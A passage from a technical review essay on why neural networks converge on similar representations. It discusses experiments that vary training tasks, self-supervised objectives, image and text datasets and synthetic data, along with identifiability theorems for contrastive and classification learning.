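Shared labels cannot explain similarities between networks that learn different tasks. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, used a 3D graphics engine to render 1.3 million pictures. Each showed a single object from one of 117 categories, in a random position and pose against a random background. The engine recorded all these properties, so the same pictures worked for several tasks. Convolutional networks learned to estimate the object's distance, its horizontal and vertical position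 or its rotation, or to identify its category or exact 3D model. Networks with the same architecture used the same optimiser, learning rate and number of training steps.

The researchers first tested how well each network's activations predicted recordings from neurons in four areas of the primate visual system: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The table gives scores averaged over five ResNet-50s per task, where 1 is a perfect score. The behaviour score measures agreement with primates' choices in object-recognition tests.

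| Training task | Outputs | Mean of four areas | IT only | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 0.399 | 0.472 | 0.107 |
| Position | 2 | 0.405 | 0.480 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 | 0.460 | 0.171 |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 | 0.501 | 0.440 |
| Exact 3D model | 548 | 0.412 | 0.509 | 0.443 |
| None (random weights) | – | 0.238 | 0.246 | 0.020 |

A network trained only to estimate distance improved on random weights by 93% as much as a network trained on categories did. In a separate test that varied the number of pictures, scores levelled off at around a million pictures and were very similar across tasks beyond that point.

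The average hides some differences. In IT, the networks trained on rotation achieved only 84% of the improvement. On other recordings from IT, spatial networks did significantly worse than category networks on two of five benchmarks and better on one. The behaviour scores differ far more, but that test uses the layer just before the output and covers only object categories, so it favours networks trained to name them.

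Xie and colleagues also compared ResNet-18s directly, using CKA on 2,000 held-out pictures, because networks with similar brain scores can still differ from one another. They measured similarity after the 3rd, 7th, 11th and 15th of the network's 18 layers. At the first three of these, networks trained on different tasks were often at least as similar as networks trained on the same task with different seeds. By the 15th layer, networks trained on different tasks had diverged, and those trained on rotation differed most from the rest. The comparison with different seeds is good evidence that the task had little effect on the early and middle layers, at least on the large directions of variation that dominate CKA.

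The engine scaled all the objects to the same length, so a small image could mean a distant object or a long one seen end-on. To tell these apart, the network probably has to work out the object's shape and pose, which would explain why it represents the object's category even though it only estimates distance.

Xie and colleagues tested a more general explanation, that networks learn to represent whatever varies in their training pictures. They compared spatial networks trained on pictures from one category with spatial networks trained on pictures from all 117. A linear classifier could read the category more accurately from the middle layers of networks trained on more categories, even though these networks were not trained to report it. The added variety also tended to make the later layers more like those of networks trained to report category, although the results were too variable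 to tell whether this was true for networks trained on rotation.

Varying the objects' positions had a similar effect on the middle layers, but made position harder to read from the last two layers of the category networks. These networks seem to have represented position in earlier layers and then discarded it, because the label did not depend on it.

Familiarity may explain part of the result on categories. The test pictures included all 117 categories, so the networks trained on one category were tested mostly on unfamiliar objects. The experiment still illustrates how a common set of pictures can produce similar representations for tasks with different targets. But it can't separate the influence of the pictures' structure from that of the architecture, because all the networks in the direct comparison shared both.

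The task appears to have a larger effect in the Taskonomy networks, which also share an architecture and a set of images. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) tested how well 23 of these networks predicted the responses of 342 single neurons in V1 and 202 in V4, recorded from two macaques. They grouped the networks by task and measured how much the median network in each group improved on random weights. In V1, every group's improvement was more than 74% of the best group's. In V4, the improvement for networks trained on two-dimensional tasks was only 16% of the best group's. Networks trained to classify scenes or objects did best in V4, and those trained to detect edges or two-dimensional keypoints did no better than random weights.

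The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. All of Xie and colleagues' tasks require a network to find an object and work out something about it in three dimensions. In V4, their spatial networks achieved 93–99% of the improvement of the category networks. The best three-dimensional tasks in Taskonomy, such as estimating the orientation of surfaces, achieved 81% of the improvement of the best network. The tasks that fell far behind were mainly two-dimensional ones, such as detecting edges, which a network can do without recognising anything. So how strong the effect of the objective looks seems to depend largely on the variety of tasks in a study. Mahner and colleagues found a similar order when they compared the Taskonomy networks with other models.

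The advantage of the classification tasks in V4 is harder to interpret. The object-classification network was trained with an ImageNet classifier as its teacher, and the macaques also saw ImageNet pictures. The network may therefore have done well partly because its teacher had been trained on similar pictures. Cadena and colleagues explicitly assume that the effect of the objective does not depend on the image statistics, but using this teacher makes that assumption less safe.

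Cadena and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on different tasks contain different information about V4. Combining the activations of two networks improved predictions by an average of 3.9% over the better of the two. Adding an untrained network, or a second copy of the same network, helped less. Some of what one network learns from its task is therefore missing from the other network, or is in a form the simple readout could not use. The scene and object networks together captured most of this extra information, and adding a third network improved predictions by only 0.4% on average.

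In contrast, Xie and colleagues found little benefit from training one network on several tasks at once. This is weaker evidence that training on each task produces the same features, because a single network has limited capacity and may lose some features as it learns others.

### Labels against self-supervision

Self-supervised learning removes human labels from the objective. For example, suppose vᵢ and vⱼ are a SimCLR network's outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. The loss is

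−log [exp(s(vᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(vᵢ, vₖ)/τ)],

where s is the cosine similarity, τ is a temperature, and the sum covers every other altered picture in the batch. This has the same form as cross-entropy, with each picture as its own class. A supervised classifier learns to ignore the differences between two spaniels, whereas SimCLR learns to ignore the differences between two copies of one spaniel.

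Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) compared self-supervised and supervised learning in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, using ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 with three seeds per method. Each block in a ResNet adds its output to a running total that passes up the network. CKA was high between the running totals at the same depth in the two kinds of network, but beyond the earliest layers, the outputs that the blocks added were much less similar. The networks seem to have reached similar intermediate representations by different steps. How similar they appear therefore depends on whether a researcher compares the running totals or the blocks' outputs.

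In the last group of blocks, the running totals diverged quickly as well. SimCLR's representations became much less sensitive to changes to the image, while the supervised network's became much closer to the arrangement of the labels. Linear probes for the ten classes became steadily more accurate with depth in both networks, so SimCLR's last layers still contained information about the classes despite being less similar to the supervised network's.

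This fits the stitching results of Bansal and colleagues, who joined self-supervised layers to a supervised network with little extra error. It may also explain why Ciernik and colleagues found strong effects of the objective in published models, since they usually compared layers at or near the output.

But the networks differed in more than their training objective. SimCLR trained for 1,300 passes through the data and the supervised networks for 300, with different batch sizes. SimCLR also trained on more heavily altered pictures. These alterations are part of the training data as well as the objective, because often training a network on pictures in the wrong colours encourages it to ignore colour. Grigg and colleagues also altered the two networks' test pictures differently. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the alterations rather than from the absence of labels.

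A better design would train four networks for the same number of steps: one supervised network and one SimCLR network with mild alterations, and another of each with strong alterations. The researcher would then show all four the same unaltered test pictures. If the supervised networks still resembled each other more than they resembled the SimCLR networks, the objective would be the likely cause. If the networks grouped by the strength of the alterations, the data would be a better explanation. The 2021 result also comes from small pictures in ten classes, so it is best treated as an early finding to check in larger models.

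More recent work has reversed the experiment by giving networks a common objective and varying what they start with. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. In each network, a frozen encoder, trained earlier by other researchers, turned each frame into features, and a new predictor learned to forecast the next frame's features. The encoders had learned from different objectives, such as reconstructing hidden parts of pictures or matching pictures with captions, but all the predictors had the same architecture.

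The researchers measured nearest-neighbour overlap with a reference predictor built on DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model. For predictors built on other transformers, the overlap rose in most environments over ten passes through the data. After one pass, the predictors were usually less alike than their encoders, and as they became more alike they did not generally move closer to their own encoders, so the similarity did not simply come from the encoders. This is fairly good evidence that learning the same dynamics made the predictors more similar.

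The objectives differed slightly because each predictor learned to forecast the features of its own encoder. A predictor built on a convolutional ResNet-18 stayed clearly different from the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the encoders also differed in size, training data and original objective. The ResNet-based model was also much worse at planning, succeeding 26% of the time on an object-pushing task, compared with 68–90% for the others. When the researchers continued training to 50 passes, the order of the models stayed broadly the same, but the overlap no longer rose steadily. The early rise may therefore not lead to a single common representation.

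## Changing natural training data

To test how much the data matter, researchers keep the objective, architecture and optimiser fixed and train networks on different images or text. They can change the domain, for example by replacing street photographs with satellite images. They can also stay within one domain and change how many examples two networks' training sets share, or change the variety of the data, for example by covering a thousand kinds of object instead of ten.

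The number of examples and training steps should stay the same, since either could change the representations on its own. But when the total is fixed, covering more kinds of object leaves fewer examples of each. With 100,000 pictures, a set covering ten kinds has 10,000 pictures of each, while a set covering a thousand kinds has only 100. If the two resulting networks differ, the cause could be the greater variety or the smaller number of examples per kind. Separating these would require another set with a thousand kinds and 10,000 pictures of each, which is a hundred times larger. Sets of the same size from different domains can also differ in variety. Ten million satellite images, many of them showing fields and forest, may contain fewer distinct things than ten million photographs from the web.

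### Training data and test stimuli

Training data shape a network's weights, while test stimuli only determine which responses the researcher compares. Testing each network on held-out examples from its own dataset changes the stimuli along with the training data, which can make the training data appear to have an effect when they have none.

The two imaginary networks from the discussion of measures represent a picture as (2a, b) and (a, 2b), where a is its shape and b its colour. Suppose a team trains one pair of networks on red shapes and another pair on red and blue shapes, and the training data make no difference, so each pair ends up with these two representations. If every test picture is red, b never varies, and subtracting the mean removes it. The two networks in a pair are left with 2a and a, which differ only in scale, so their CKA is 1. If the test pictures include both red and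 blue shapes, their CKA is 0.47, as before.

| | Tested on red shapes | Tested on red and blue shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on red shapes | 1 | 0.47 |
| Trained on red and blue shapes | 1 | 0.47 |

A team that tests each pair of networks on the kind of picture it was trained on gets a similarity of 1 for the first pair and 0.47 for the second, and wrongly concludes that varied training data make networks less alike. Testing both pairs on the same pictures shows that the training data had no effect.

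The concern applies to the evidence for convergence in general. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* started from the question of whether commonly used test sets might confound the apparent convergence of large models. Using one test set for all the networks removes the error in the example, but the set can still favour one network's training data, as with ImageNet and Places365.

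### Shared examples and shared tasks

Suppose two networks each train on n examples and share a fraction s of them. If s = 1, the networks differ only in seed, and their similarity is the ceiling. If s = 0, they share no examples, but both training sets still come from the same distribution if the examples were divided at random.

A simple model shows what to expect. Say that each network's table of similarities between stimuli is the sum of two parts. One part, with variance V, is what any large sample from the distribution would produce. The other is an error, with variance E, that depends on the particular sample. If the two networks' errors correlate in proportion to the examples they share, and we ignore differences due to the seed, the expected correlation between their tables is

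(V + sE) / (V + E).

With V = 4 and E = 1, the correlation rises from 0.80 when the networks share no examples to 1 when they share all of them. If ten times as much data reduces E to 0.1, the correlation is 0.98 even with no shared examples. The effect of overlap therefore mainly measures how much a representation depends on particular examples. With enough data, the effect should nearly disappear, whether networks converge because of the world or because people made the data. The case would be different if the team gave each network separate classes, such as animals for one and vehicles for the other, because the distributions would differ too.

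Vu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied how much two models' training data overlapped and how much their tasks overlapped, using models that ranged from small classifiers to large language models. An earlier version by Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, did some of the work on tasks with ColorShapeDigit800K, a purpose-built collection of pictures that combine a colour, a shape and a digit. The same pictures can serve several tasks. One network could learn to report the colour and shape while another learned to report the shape and digit, so their tasks would share one label. This changes the objective but not the data.

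Models that shared more of their training data or task tended to have more similar representations in many of the settings. The evidence was clear for image and text classifiers, but the trends were weaker in language generation. One possible reason, suggested by the formula above, is that a model trained on a very large amount of text depends little on any one part of it. Language models that start from the same published weights would also share most of what they learned before the experiment began, so changing the overlap in later training might have little effect. A weak effect of overlap would not show that the data are unimportant, because two models can share no sentences and still learn from the same kind of writing.

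Vu and colleagues also found that vision models with higher similarity scores were more vulnerable to the same adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. If many deployed models learn from the same web data, an attack developed on one may be more likely to work on the others.

### Photographs of objects, scenes and faces

In an earlier experiment, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) changed the domain of the training pictures, which they called varying the "visual diet" (*A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*). They trained modified AlexNet networks with a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, but with five altered copies of each picture. The method needs no labels, so they could use the same objective for any collection of pictures.

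The baseline network learned from ImageNet. Others learned from a second collection of object pictures, from scenes or from close-up faces. Two more learned from a mixture of objects, scenes and faces, one with as many pictures in each pass as the baseline and the other with three times as many.

Konkle and Alvarez compared each network with fMRI recordings, which measure brain activity through changes in blood flow. They used regression to predict the response of each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue) from the network's units. They then correlated the predicted distances between pictures with the measured ones. Across brain regions and two sets of test pictures, the networks' correlations differed from the baseline's by less than 0.044 on average, with differences ranging from −0.202 to 0.040.

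The network trained on faces was a clear outlier on only one set of test pictures, which showed eight items, some of them animals, in five orientations each. In the two later stages of visual processing that the researchers examined, its difference from the baseline was more than three standard deviations worse than the other differences typically were. On the other set, 72 everyday objects, it was only slightly worse than the baseline in the first of those stages and no different in the second. Anyone who had used only this set would have concluded that training on faces works nearly as well as training on objects.

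The small average difference is weaker evidence than it looks. In early visual areas, untrained networks predicted the brain about as well as trained ones, so the choice of training pictures could make little difference there. In the last stage, the original networks captured only 32% of the explainable variance for the everyday objects, and a comparison is unlikely to detect what one network lacks if all the networks do badly. The regression step also reweights each network's units to fit the brain data, which can hide differences between networks in how prominent features are.

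Still, the result is plausible for collections as similar as ImageNet and Places. It agrees with the finding that CLIP models trained on different web datasets had similar universality scores. Mahner and colleagues' network trained only on faces also had unusually low universality, although it may be the same network that Konkle and Alvarez trained.

### Satellite images and cells

People took all the photographs in that experiment, mostly from roughly eye level. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) included images much less like everyday photographs. They trained the Large version of DINOv3 from scratch three times, once on human-centred images from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, once on satellite images, and once on fluorescence microscope images of cells.

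Each network had 300 million weights in 24 layers and trained for 5 million steps on 10 million images. With 2,048 images in a batch, it would have trained on each image about a thousand times. The settings were otherwise the same, so the comparison is much better controlled than one between published models.

Raugel and colleagues compared the networks with two kinds of brain recording. The fMRI data, which show where activity occurs, came from eight people who had each looked at 10,000 natural scenes. The MEG data, which use magnetic fields to show when activity occurs, came from four people who had looked at 22,500 pictures of 1,800 kinds of object. The researchers computed three scores:

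- The **encoding score** is the correlation between measured brain responses and responses predicted from the network by linear regression, on held-out pictures.
- The **spatial score** measures whether deeper layers best predict regions further from V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins.
- The **temporal score** measures whether deeper layers best predict later activity.

The largest DINOv3 model, trained on 1.7 billion human-centred images, had an encoding score of 0.45 in the best voxel. It scored 0.34 in MT, an area at the side of the visual cortex, and 0.28 in VMV2, an area on its underside. The average over all voxels was 0.09, up from 0.03 before training.

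Training improved all three scores for each of the three networks, whatever images they were trained on. The networks trained only on images of cells or of the ground from above therefore learned something that helped to predict how people respond to ordinary photographs. However, the human-centred network scored significantly higher on all three, and its advantage appeared in most regions.

| Region | Role | Comparison of encoding scores |
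|---|---|---|
| V1 | Early visual processing | Human-centred network higher, p < .001 |
| IFSa | Part of the prefrontal cortex, far from V1 | Human-centred network higher, p < .001 |

Raugel and colleagues plot the encoding scores for each region but do not give the numerical values. They conclude that the satellite and cell networks partially converge with the brain in early visual areas, probably because all three kinds of image share low-level statistics. For example, edges and changes of texture occur in photographs of streets, coastlines and cell membranes.

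The order in which networks learn fits this account. During the training of the largest model, its encoding score reached half its final value early for V1 and much later for prefrontal regions. Across regions, the time taken to reach this point correlated with distance from V1 (r = 0.91) and with how much the region expands between infancy and adulthood (r = 0.88). It seems that networks can learn the features found in early visual areas from almost any natural images, but need more data, and probably data of the right kind, to learn those found in later regions.

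Raugel and colleagues describe using a Wilcoxon test across participants. With eight people, the paired version of this test can't give a p-value below about 0.004, so the smaller p-values reported for these comparisons probably come from testing across something more numerous, such as voxels or stages of training. These would all come from the same three networks, one for each kind of image, so the test can't show how much the scores would change with a new random seed. Differences between seeds are unlikely to explain an advantage that appears on all three scores, but they could affect its size.

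All the test pictures showed everyday scenes and objects, which is a more serious limitation. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the human-centred network does better because brains also learn from such scenes. But that network would have an advantage on pictures similar to its training images even if the brain's experience didn't matter. Scanning people while they look at satellite images would help separate the two explanations. If the satellite network predicted those brain responses best, the similarity between training and test images would be the better explanation. If the human-centred network still predicted them best, the result would support Raugel and colleagues' explanation.

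Like the earlier comparisons with brains, this one is only indirect evidence about how similar the networks are to one another. Suppose two networks each predict a voxel's responses with a correlation of 0.45. The correlation between their predictions could be anything from

2(0.45)² − 1 ≈ −0.60

to 1. Comparing the three networks directly, on photographs, satellite images and cells, would be a relatively cheap addition and would address convergence between models.

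Even a direct comparison would not fully separate structure in the world from human selection, because satellites and microscopes record different parts of the world than phone cameras do. At 0.6 metres per pixel, a car in the satellite images covers about eight pixels by three, and a dog covers one or two. A network can't learn to tell spaniels from terriers from such images, however distinct the breeds are in the world. We would expect the lower brain scores if human-made data drive the similarity, but a defender of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can reasonably reply that the new data lacked the relevant information. The result counts against the idea that architecture and objective alone determine the representation, since both were the same in all three networks.

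### Circles and maps from word statistics

These experiments show that the data matter, but they don't explain how a property of the data becomes a property of the representation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains this for some words. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and that a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of cities from a model's activations. Karkada and colleagues derive these arrangements from how often words occur near one another.

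They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word a single vector and learn only from pairs of words that occur close together. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) their individual probabilities. Previous work had shown that these models approximately learn the strongest patterns in the table

M(i, j) = 2[P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)] ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))].

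The expression on the right is the pointwise mutual information from Huh and colleagues' derivation, applied here to words. Each pattern is an eigenvector of M, and its strength is the corresponding eigenvalue. The pattern supplies one coordinate of every word's vector, multiplied by the square root of that eigenvalue.

The main assumption is *translation symmetry*, which means that how often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them. January and March would have the same value of M as June and August. Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. One pattern in this table is constant, and subtracting the mean removes it. The remaining patterns give these coordinates:

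| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

In the first two coordinates, the seasons lie in order around a circle. The third adds a smaller ripple, which alternates from one season to the next. The circle arises because winter is as close to spring as spring is to summer, not because anyone built it into the model.

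The same mathematics applies to twelve months, with more waves. In general, the coordinates are sine and cosine waves, and the slowest waves are the strongest if M falls off smoothly with distance. Historical years form an open curve because they do not wrap around. For places, M depends on distance across a map, and the strongest patterns change slowly from one side of the map to the other. A linear probe can combine a few of these patterns to recover a place's coordinates, and adding faster waves makes the estimate more precise.

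Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, in larger text-embedding models and in the internal activations of large language models. In all these models, for example, the strongest patterns for the 48 contiguous US states varied slowly across the country, much as they do in a theoretical model based only on distance.

They also tested what happens without direct evidence, by deleting every entry that paired one month with another in a table of 25,000 words from English Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out May, which has other meanings). Each month's position can be recovered from the seasonal words around it, since "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough, but number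 words such as "one" and "seventeen" did not work.

The theory explains this robustness. The strength of the seasonal patterns grows in proportion to the number of words affected by the time of year. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months removes a fixed amount, which becomes negligible when that number is large. Two models could therefore learn the same circle from texts that differ in many details, as long as the time of year affects enough words in both.

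Karkada and colleagues attribute the circle to the data because it already appears in word embeddings. Word embedding models have no transformer layers or attention heads and learn from a much simpler objective, so the circle doesn't require a transformer's architecture or training objective. This is stronger evidence for the role of the data than finding the same circle in several transformers would be. However, the proofs cover only word embeddings. A large language model could form the same circle for other reasons, and it uses context in ways the theory doesn't describe. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" refers to the month, the circle becomes more regular as the activations pass through the layers.

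Attributing a representation's symmetry to the training data also doesn't explain where the data got that symmetry. Seasons exist whether or not anyone writes about them, but people chose to divide the year into twelve named months. A model trained on Canadian text and one trained on Australian text should both arrange the months in a circle, since the months have the same order in both countries. But "beach" would lie near July in the Canadian model and near January in the Australian one. A test set of only month names would show almost perfect agreement between the models, and adding words about the weather would lower it.

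For large language models, the evidence is a close match between predicted and observed shapes. A stronger test would change the statistics of the text, train new models on the changed text and check whether the representations change as predicted. Researchers have done this with edited text in the work on numbers described later.

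## Training on synthetic data

Researchers who generate their training data can set all of its statistics, while editing existing text changes only some of them. Unlike with natural data, they know the factors behind every example, such as an object's shape and position, and can check which of these a network represents. They can also leave out objects, meaning and most human selection, and see how similar the learned representations still are.

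### Independent shape, texture and colour

In ordinary photographs, bananas are curved, smooth and yellow, so it is hard to tell which of these features a network has learned. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) introduces a dataset called Trifeature to separate such features. Its 100,000 pictures include 100 versions of every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, so an object's shape gives no clue to its colour or texture.

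They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to identify one feature (colour, shape or texture), then used linear probes to look for all three in the upper layers. The probes could already read much of this information from untrained networks. Before training, colour was the easiest feature to read, followed by shape and then texture, and a probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training made the target feature easier to read, unless it was already perfectly readable. It generally made the other two harder to read, although the probes still did better than chance.

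Training networks on different features made their representations less similar. In representational similarity analysis, a network trained on one feature was more similar to an untrained network than to a network trained on another feature. The task affected similarity much more than the architecture or the choice of upper layer did. The similarity between two networks trained on the same feature, which serves as a ceiling, also depended on the task. It averaged 0.624 for shape and only 0.408 for texture, compared with 0.619 for two untrained networks.

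Hermann and Lampinen's results seem to conflict with those of Xie and colleagues, whose networks had similar early and middle layers whichever property of a rendered object they were trained to predict. This is probably because Hermann and Lampinen compared only upper layers, where Xie's networks also diverged, and because estimating an object's distance requires information about its shape, whereas naming its colour does not. Training on the same pictures seems to produce similar representations mainly when the tasks need some of the same information.

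Natural test pictures could hide this kind of divergence. Suppose one network represents only shape, a = ±1, and another only colour, b = ±1, with both values of each equally common. If a and b have correlation ρ across the test stimuli, the networks' linear CKA is ρ². When a = b in 95% of the stimuli, ρ is 0.9 and CKA is 0.81, although the networks have no feature in common. CKA is 0 when shape and colour are independent. Test stimuli with independent factors are therefore useful even for comparing networks trained on photographs.

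### Competition between features

Hermann and Lampinen also drew samples from Trifeature in which two features always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could predict the label from either feature. Networks of both architectures favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Before training, probes also decoded colour most accurately and texture least accurately. The less favoured feature was sometimes harder to decode after training than in an untrained network, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly.

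In other samples, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched it only some of the time. The second feature rose above its untrained level only when the match rate reached 90%, and then only slightly.

Networks can even prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one that is harder to extract. In a further experiment, small networks were trained to predict a label from two features of 32 binary inputs. The hard feature, which no linear map could extract, agreed with the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the easy feature agreed with the label, and the networks already preferred it when it was right only 80% of the time. The networks had only 256 training examples, so they might rely more on the hard feature with more data.

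A feature's difficulty affects its prominence even without this competition. When Lampinen and colleagues gave each feature its own output, the easy features usually accounted for more of the representation's variance, partly because networks learned them sooner. The easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

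This imbalance can make the features compete again in later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the finished representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly reliable, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Models built on the same pretrained network could therefore share a preference that came from that network, which a researcher might mistake for convergence.

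Networks trained on the same hard feature were not especially alike, partly because a network can compute such a feature in several ways. For example, the function XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network could compute it with one unit for "at least one input is 1" and one for "both are 1", while another network could use one unit for "only the first is 1" and one for "only the second is 1".

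| Inputs | XOR | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Network A computes the answer by subtracting its second unit from its first, and network B by adding its two units. Both are always right, but their CKA is only 0.20. Network A represents the second and third rows identically, and network B does the same with the first and last, so no function, linear or nonlinear, can fully convert either representation into the other.

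### Identifiability in contrastive learning

XOR has several solutions that are not equivalent. The identifiability theorems mentioned earlier give conditions under which every optimal network must recover the same hidden factors.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved such a theorem for contrastive learning. They describe each picture as x = g(z), where z is a list of hidden factors and g is an unknown process that turns factors into pictures, such as a rendering engine. The theorem assumes that:

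- the factors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1;
- the two pictures in a matching pair have similar factors, with a probability p(z̃ | z) proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where κ sets how close they are;
- g never produces the same picture from different factors;
- the network's outputs also lie on a sphere with the same number of dimensions, and the network is flexible enough to match the distribution of pairs;
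- training reaches the lowest possible loss, with an unlimited number of non-matching pictures for comparison.

Let h(z) = f(g(z)) be the network's representation of a picture with factors z, and let τ be the temperature in the loss. The proof has three steps. First, minimising the loss amounts to fitting a model of the pairs, in which p(z̃ | z) is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ), to their true distribution. Second, a perfect fit requires

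h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃,

so the network preserves all inner products up to a constant. Third, the only maps of a sphere that do this are rotations and reflections, with a change of scale.

Two networks that meet these conditions can differ only by a rotation or reflection and a change of scale, so they have a CKA of 1 and identical nearest neighbours. This result does not depend on the process g. One network could be trained on photographs and the other on drawings, and their representations would still match in this way if the factors and the pairs had the same distributions. This is close to the idealised argument of Huh and colleagues, and it makes explicit that the two learners have to share those distributions.

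A related theorem covers factors that fill a box instead of a sphere. If similar pairs are defined by a suitable distance other than the Euclidean one, and the loss uses the same distance, the network recovers each factor in a separate unit, apart from order, sign and scale. Individual units would then correspond between networks, which one-to-one matching tests for.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theory on 250,000 rendered images of an object above a coloured floor. Ten factors controlled the object's position, rotation and colour, the floor's colour, and the position and colour of a spotlight. They trained ResNet-18s with contrastive losses, then used linear regression to predict the factors from the networks' outputs on new images.

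| Training condition | Variance in the factors explained |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions about the data match | 96.7% |
| The pairs follow a different distribution from the one the loss assumes | 96.9% |
| The outputs lie on a sphere, although the factors fill a box | 65.7% |
| The outputs lie on a sphere, and the pairs are altered copies of pictures | 45.5% |

The theory's predictions held under one mismatch with its assumptions but not under the others. The last condition is the closest to ordinary practice, since methods such as SimCLR use both spherical outputs and altered copies. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the further drop to the alterations, which produce pairs that don't match the loss's assumptions. One likely reason is that recoloured copies encourage a network to ignore colour, and three of the ten factors were colours.

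In simulations with ten factors and no images, linear recovery was usually above 98%, even with the wrong distributions. It fell sharply when the factors' overall distribution was more concentrated than that of the matching pairs, because matching pairs were then no closer together than random pairs. Recovery of individual factors was less reliable. In an unbounded space with normal distributions, the score for matching single units to single factors was only 58%, because nothing in the data distinguished one rotation of the factors from another.

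### Identifiability in classification

Labels can identify factors too. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each class c has a centre v_c on a sphere, and that the factors z of its pictures cluster around v_c with probability proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). As before, g must produce different pictures from different factors. There must also be enough classes, spread widely enough, that their centres do not all lie in one flat slice of the space.

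The main idea needs only a line of algebra. If the classes are equally common, the log odds of class c over class c′, given factors z, are κ(v_c − v_c′)·z. The classifier computes its own log odds from the representation f(x), using output weights w_c and a scaling factor β. At the lowest possible cross-entropy the two agree for every pair of classes:

β(w_c − w_c′)·f(x) = κ(v_c − v_c′)·z.

With enough classes, these linear equations determine f(x) as a linear function of z, which has the same number of dimensions. A linear map could then recover every factor from a network trained only on class labels.

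This result is compatible with neural collapse, in which a classifier discards the differences within a class, because the two make different assumptions about the labels. In this model the classes overlap, so a picture between two centres could belong to either, and its position can be inferred from its label probabilities. If every picture has one certain label, the probabilities contain no information about its position within the class. Photographs of spaniels and fire engines are much closer to the second case, so the theorem probably explains less about ordinary classifiers than its generality suggests.

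The simulations by Reizinger and colleagues fit this reading. With five dimensions and 100 classes, linear regression recovered 99.8% of the variance in the factors. Recovery fell to 65.5% when the researchers packed each class five times more tightly around its centre, and to 82.1% when they used 20 dimensions instead of five. Neither change violates an assumption about the data, but the theorem describes a perfect optimum, and the networks trained on only 1,000 examples. Changes that did violate an assumption had mixed effects. Recovery was 99.6% with normally distributed factors and 85.4% with a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails.

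They also trained ResNet-18s to classify the objects in several sets of simple pictures. In one set, a linear map from the network's activations predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the raw pixels. In another, it predicted horizontal position with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.28. Hermann and Lampinen had found that training on one feature makes the others harder to read, but they compared trained networks with untrained ones. Both results can hold because a feature can be easier to read from an untrained network than from the pixels.

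The evidence from photographs is weaker. In ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet in which people labelled properties such as unusual pose or brightness, linear classifiers could predict most of these properties from trained networks' representations better than chance. They could also predict some, such as brightness, from untrained networks or raw pixels. Predicting a yes-or-no property better than chance is much less than recovering a factor.

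These theorems imply only a limited form of convergence. If a contrastive network and a classifier both recover the same factors up to a linear map, linear regression can predict either network's representation from the other's. Their CKA could still be low, because the classification theorem allows some factors to be stretched more than others.

Networks can also have similar representations without recovering the true factors. For example, two networks trained on recoloured copies might both discard colour and have identical representations. Roeder and colleagues proved in 2020 that models trained with certain objectives have linearly related representations, but Reizinger and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't link these representations to the true factors. High similarity between networks is therefore weak evidence that they have recovered the factors that generated the data.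 The theorems also assume that training reaches the optimum and that the architecture can represent it, so they can't show that the choice of architecture is unimportant in practice.

### Training without objects or meaning

Datasets like Trifeature still use features that people chose because they notice them, such as shape, texture and colour. Other researchers have tried to remove all recognisable content.

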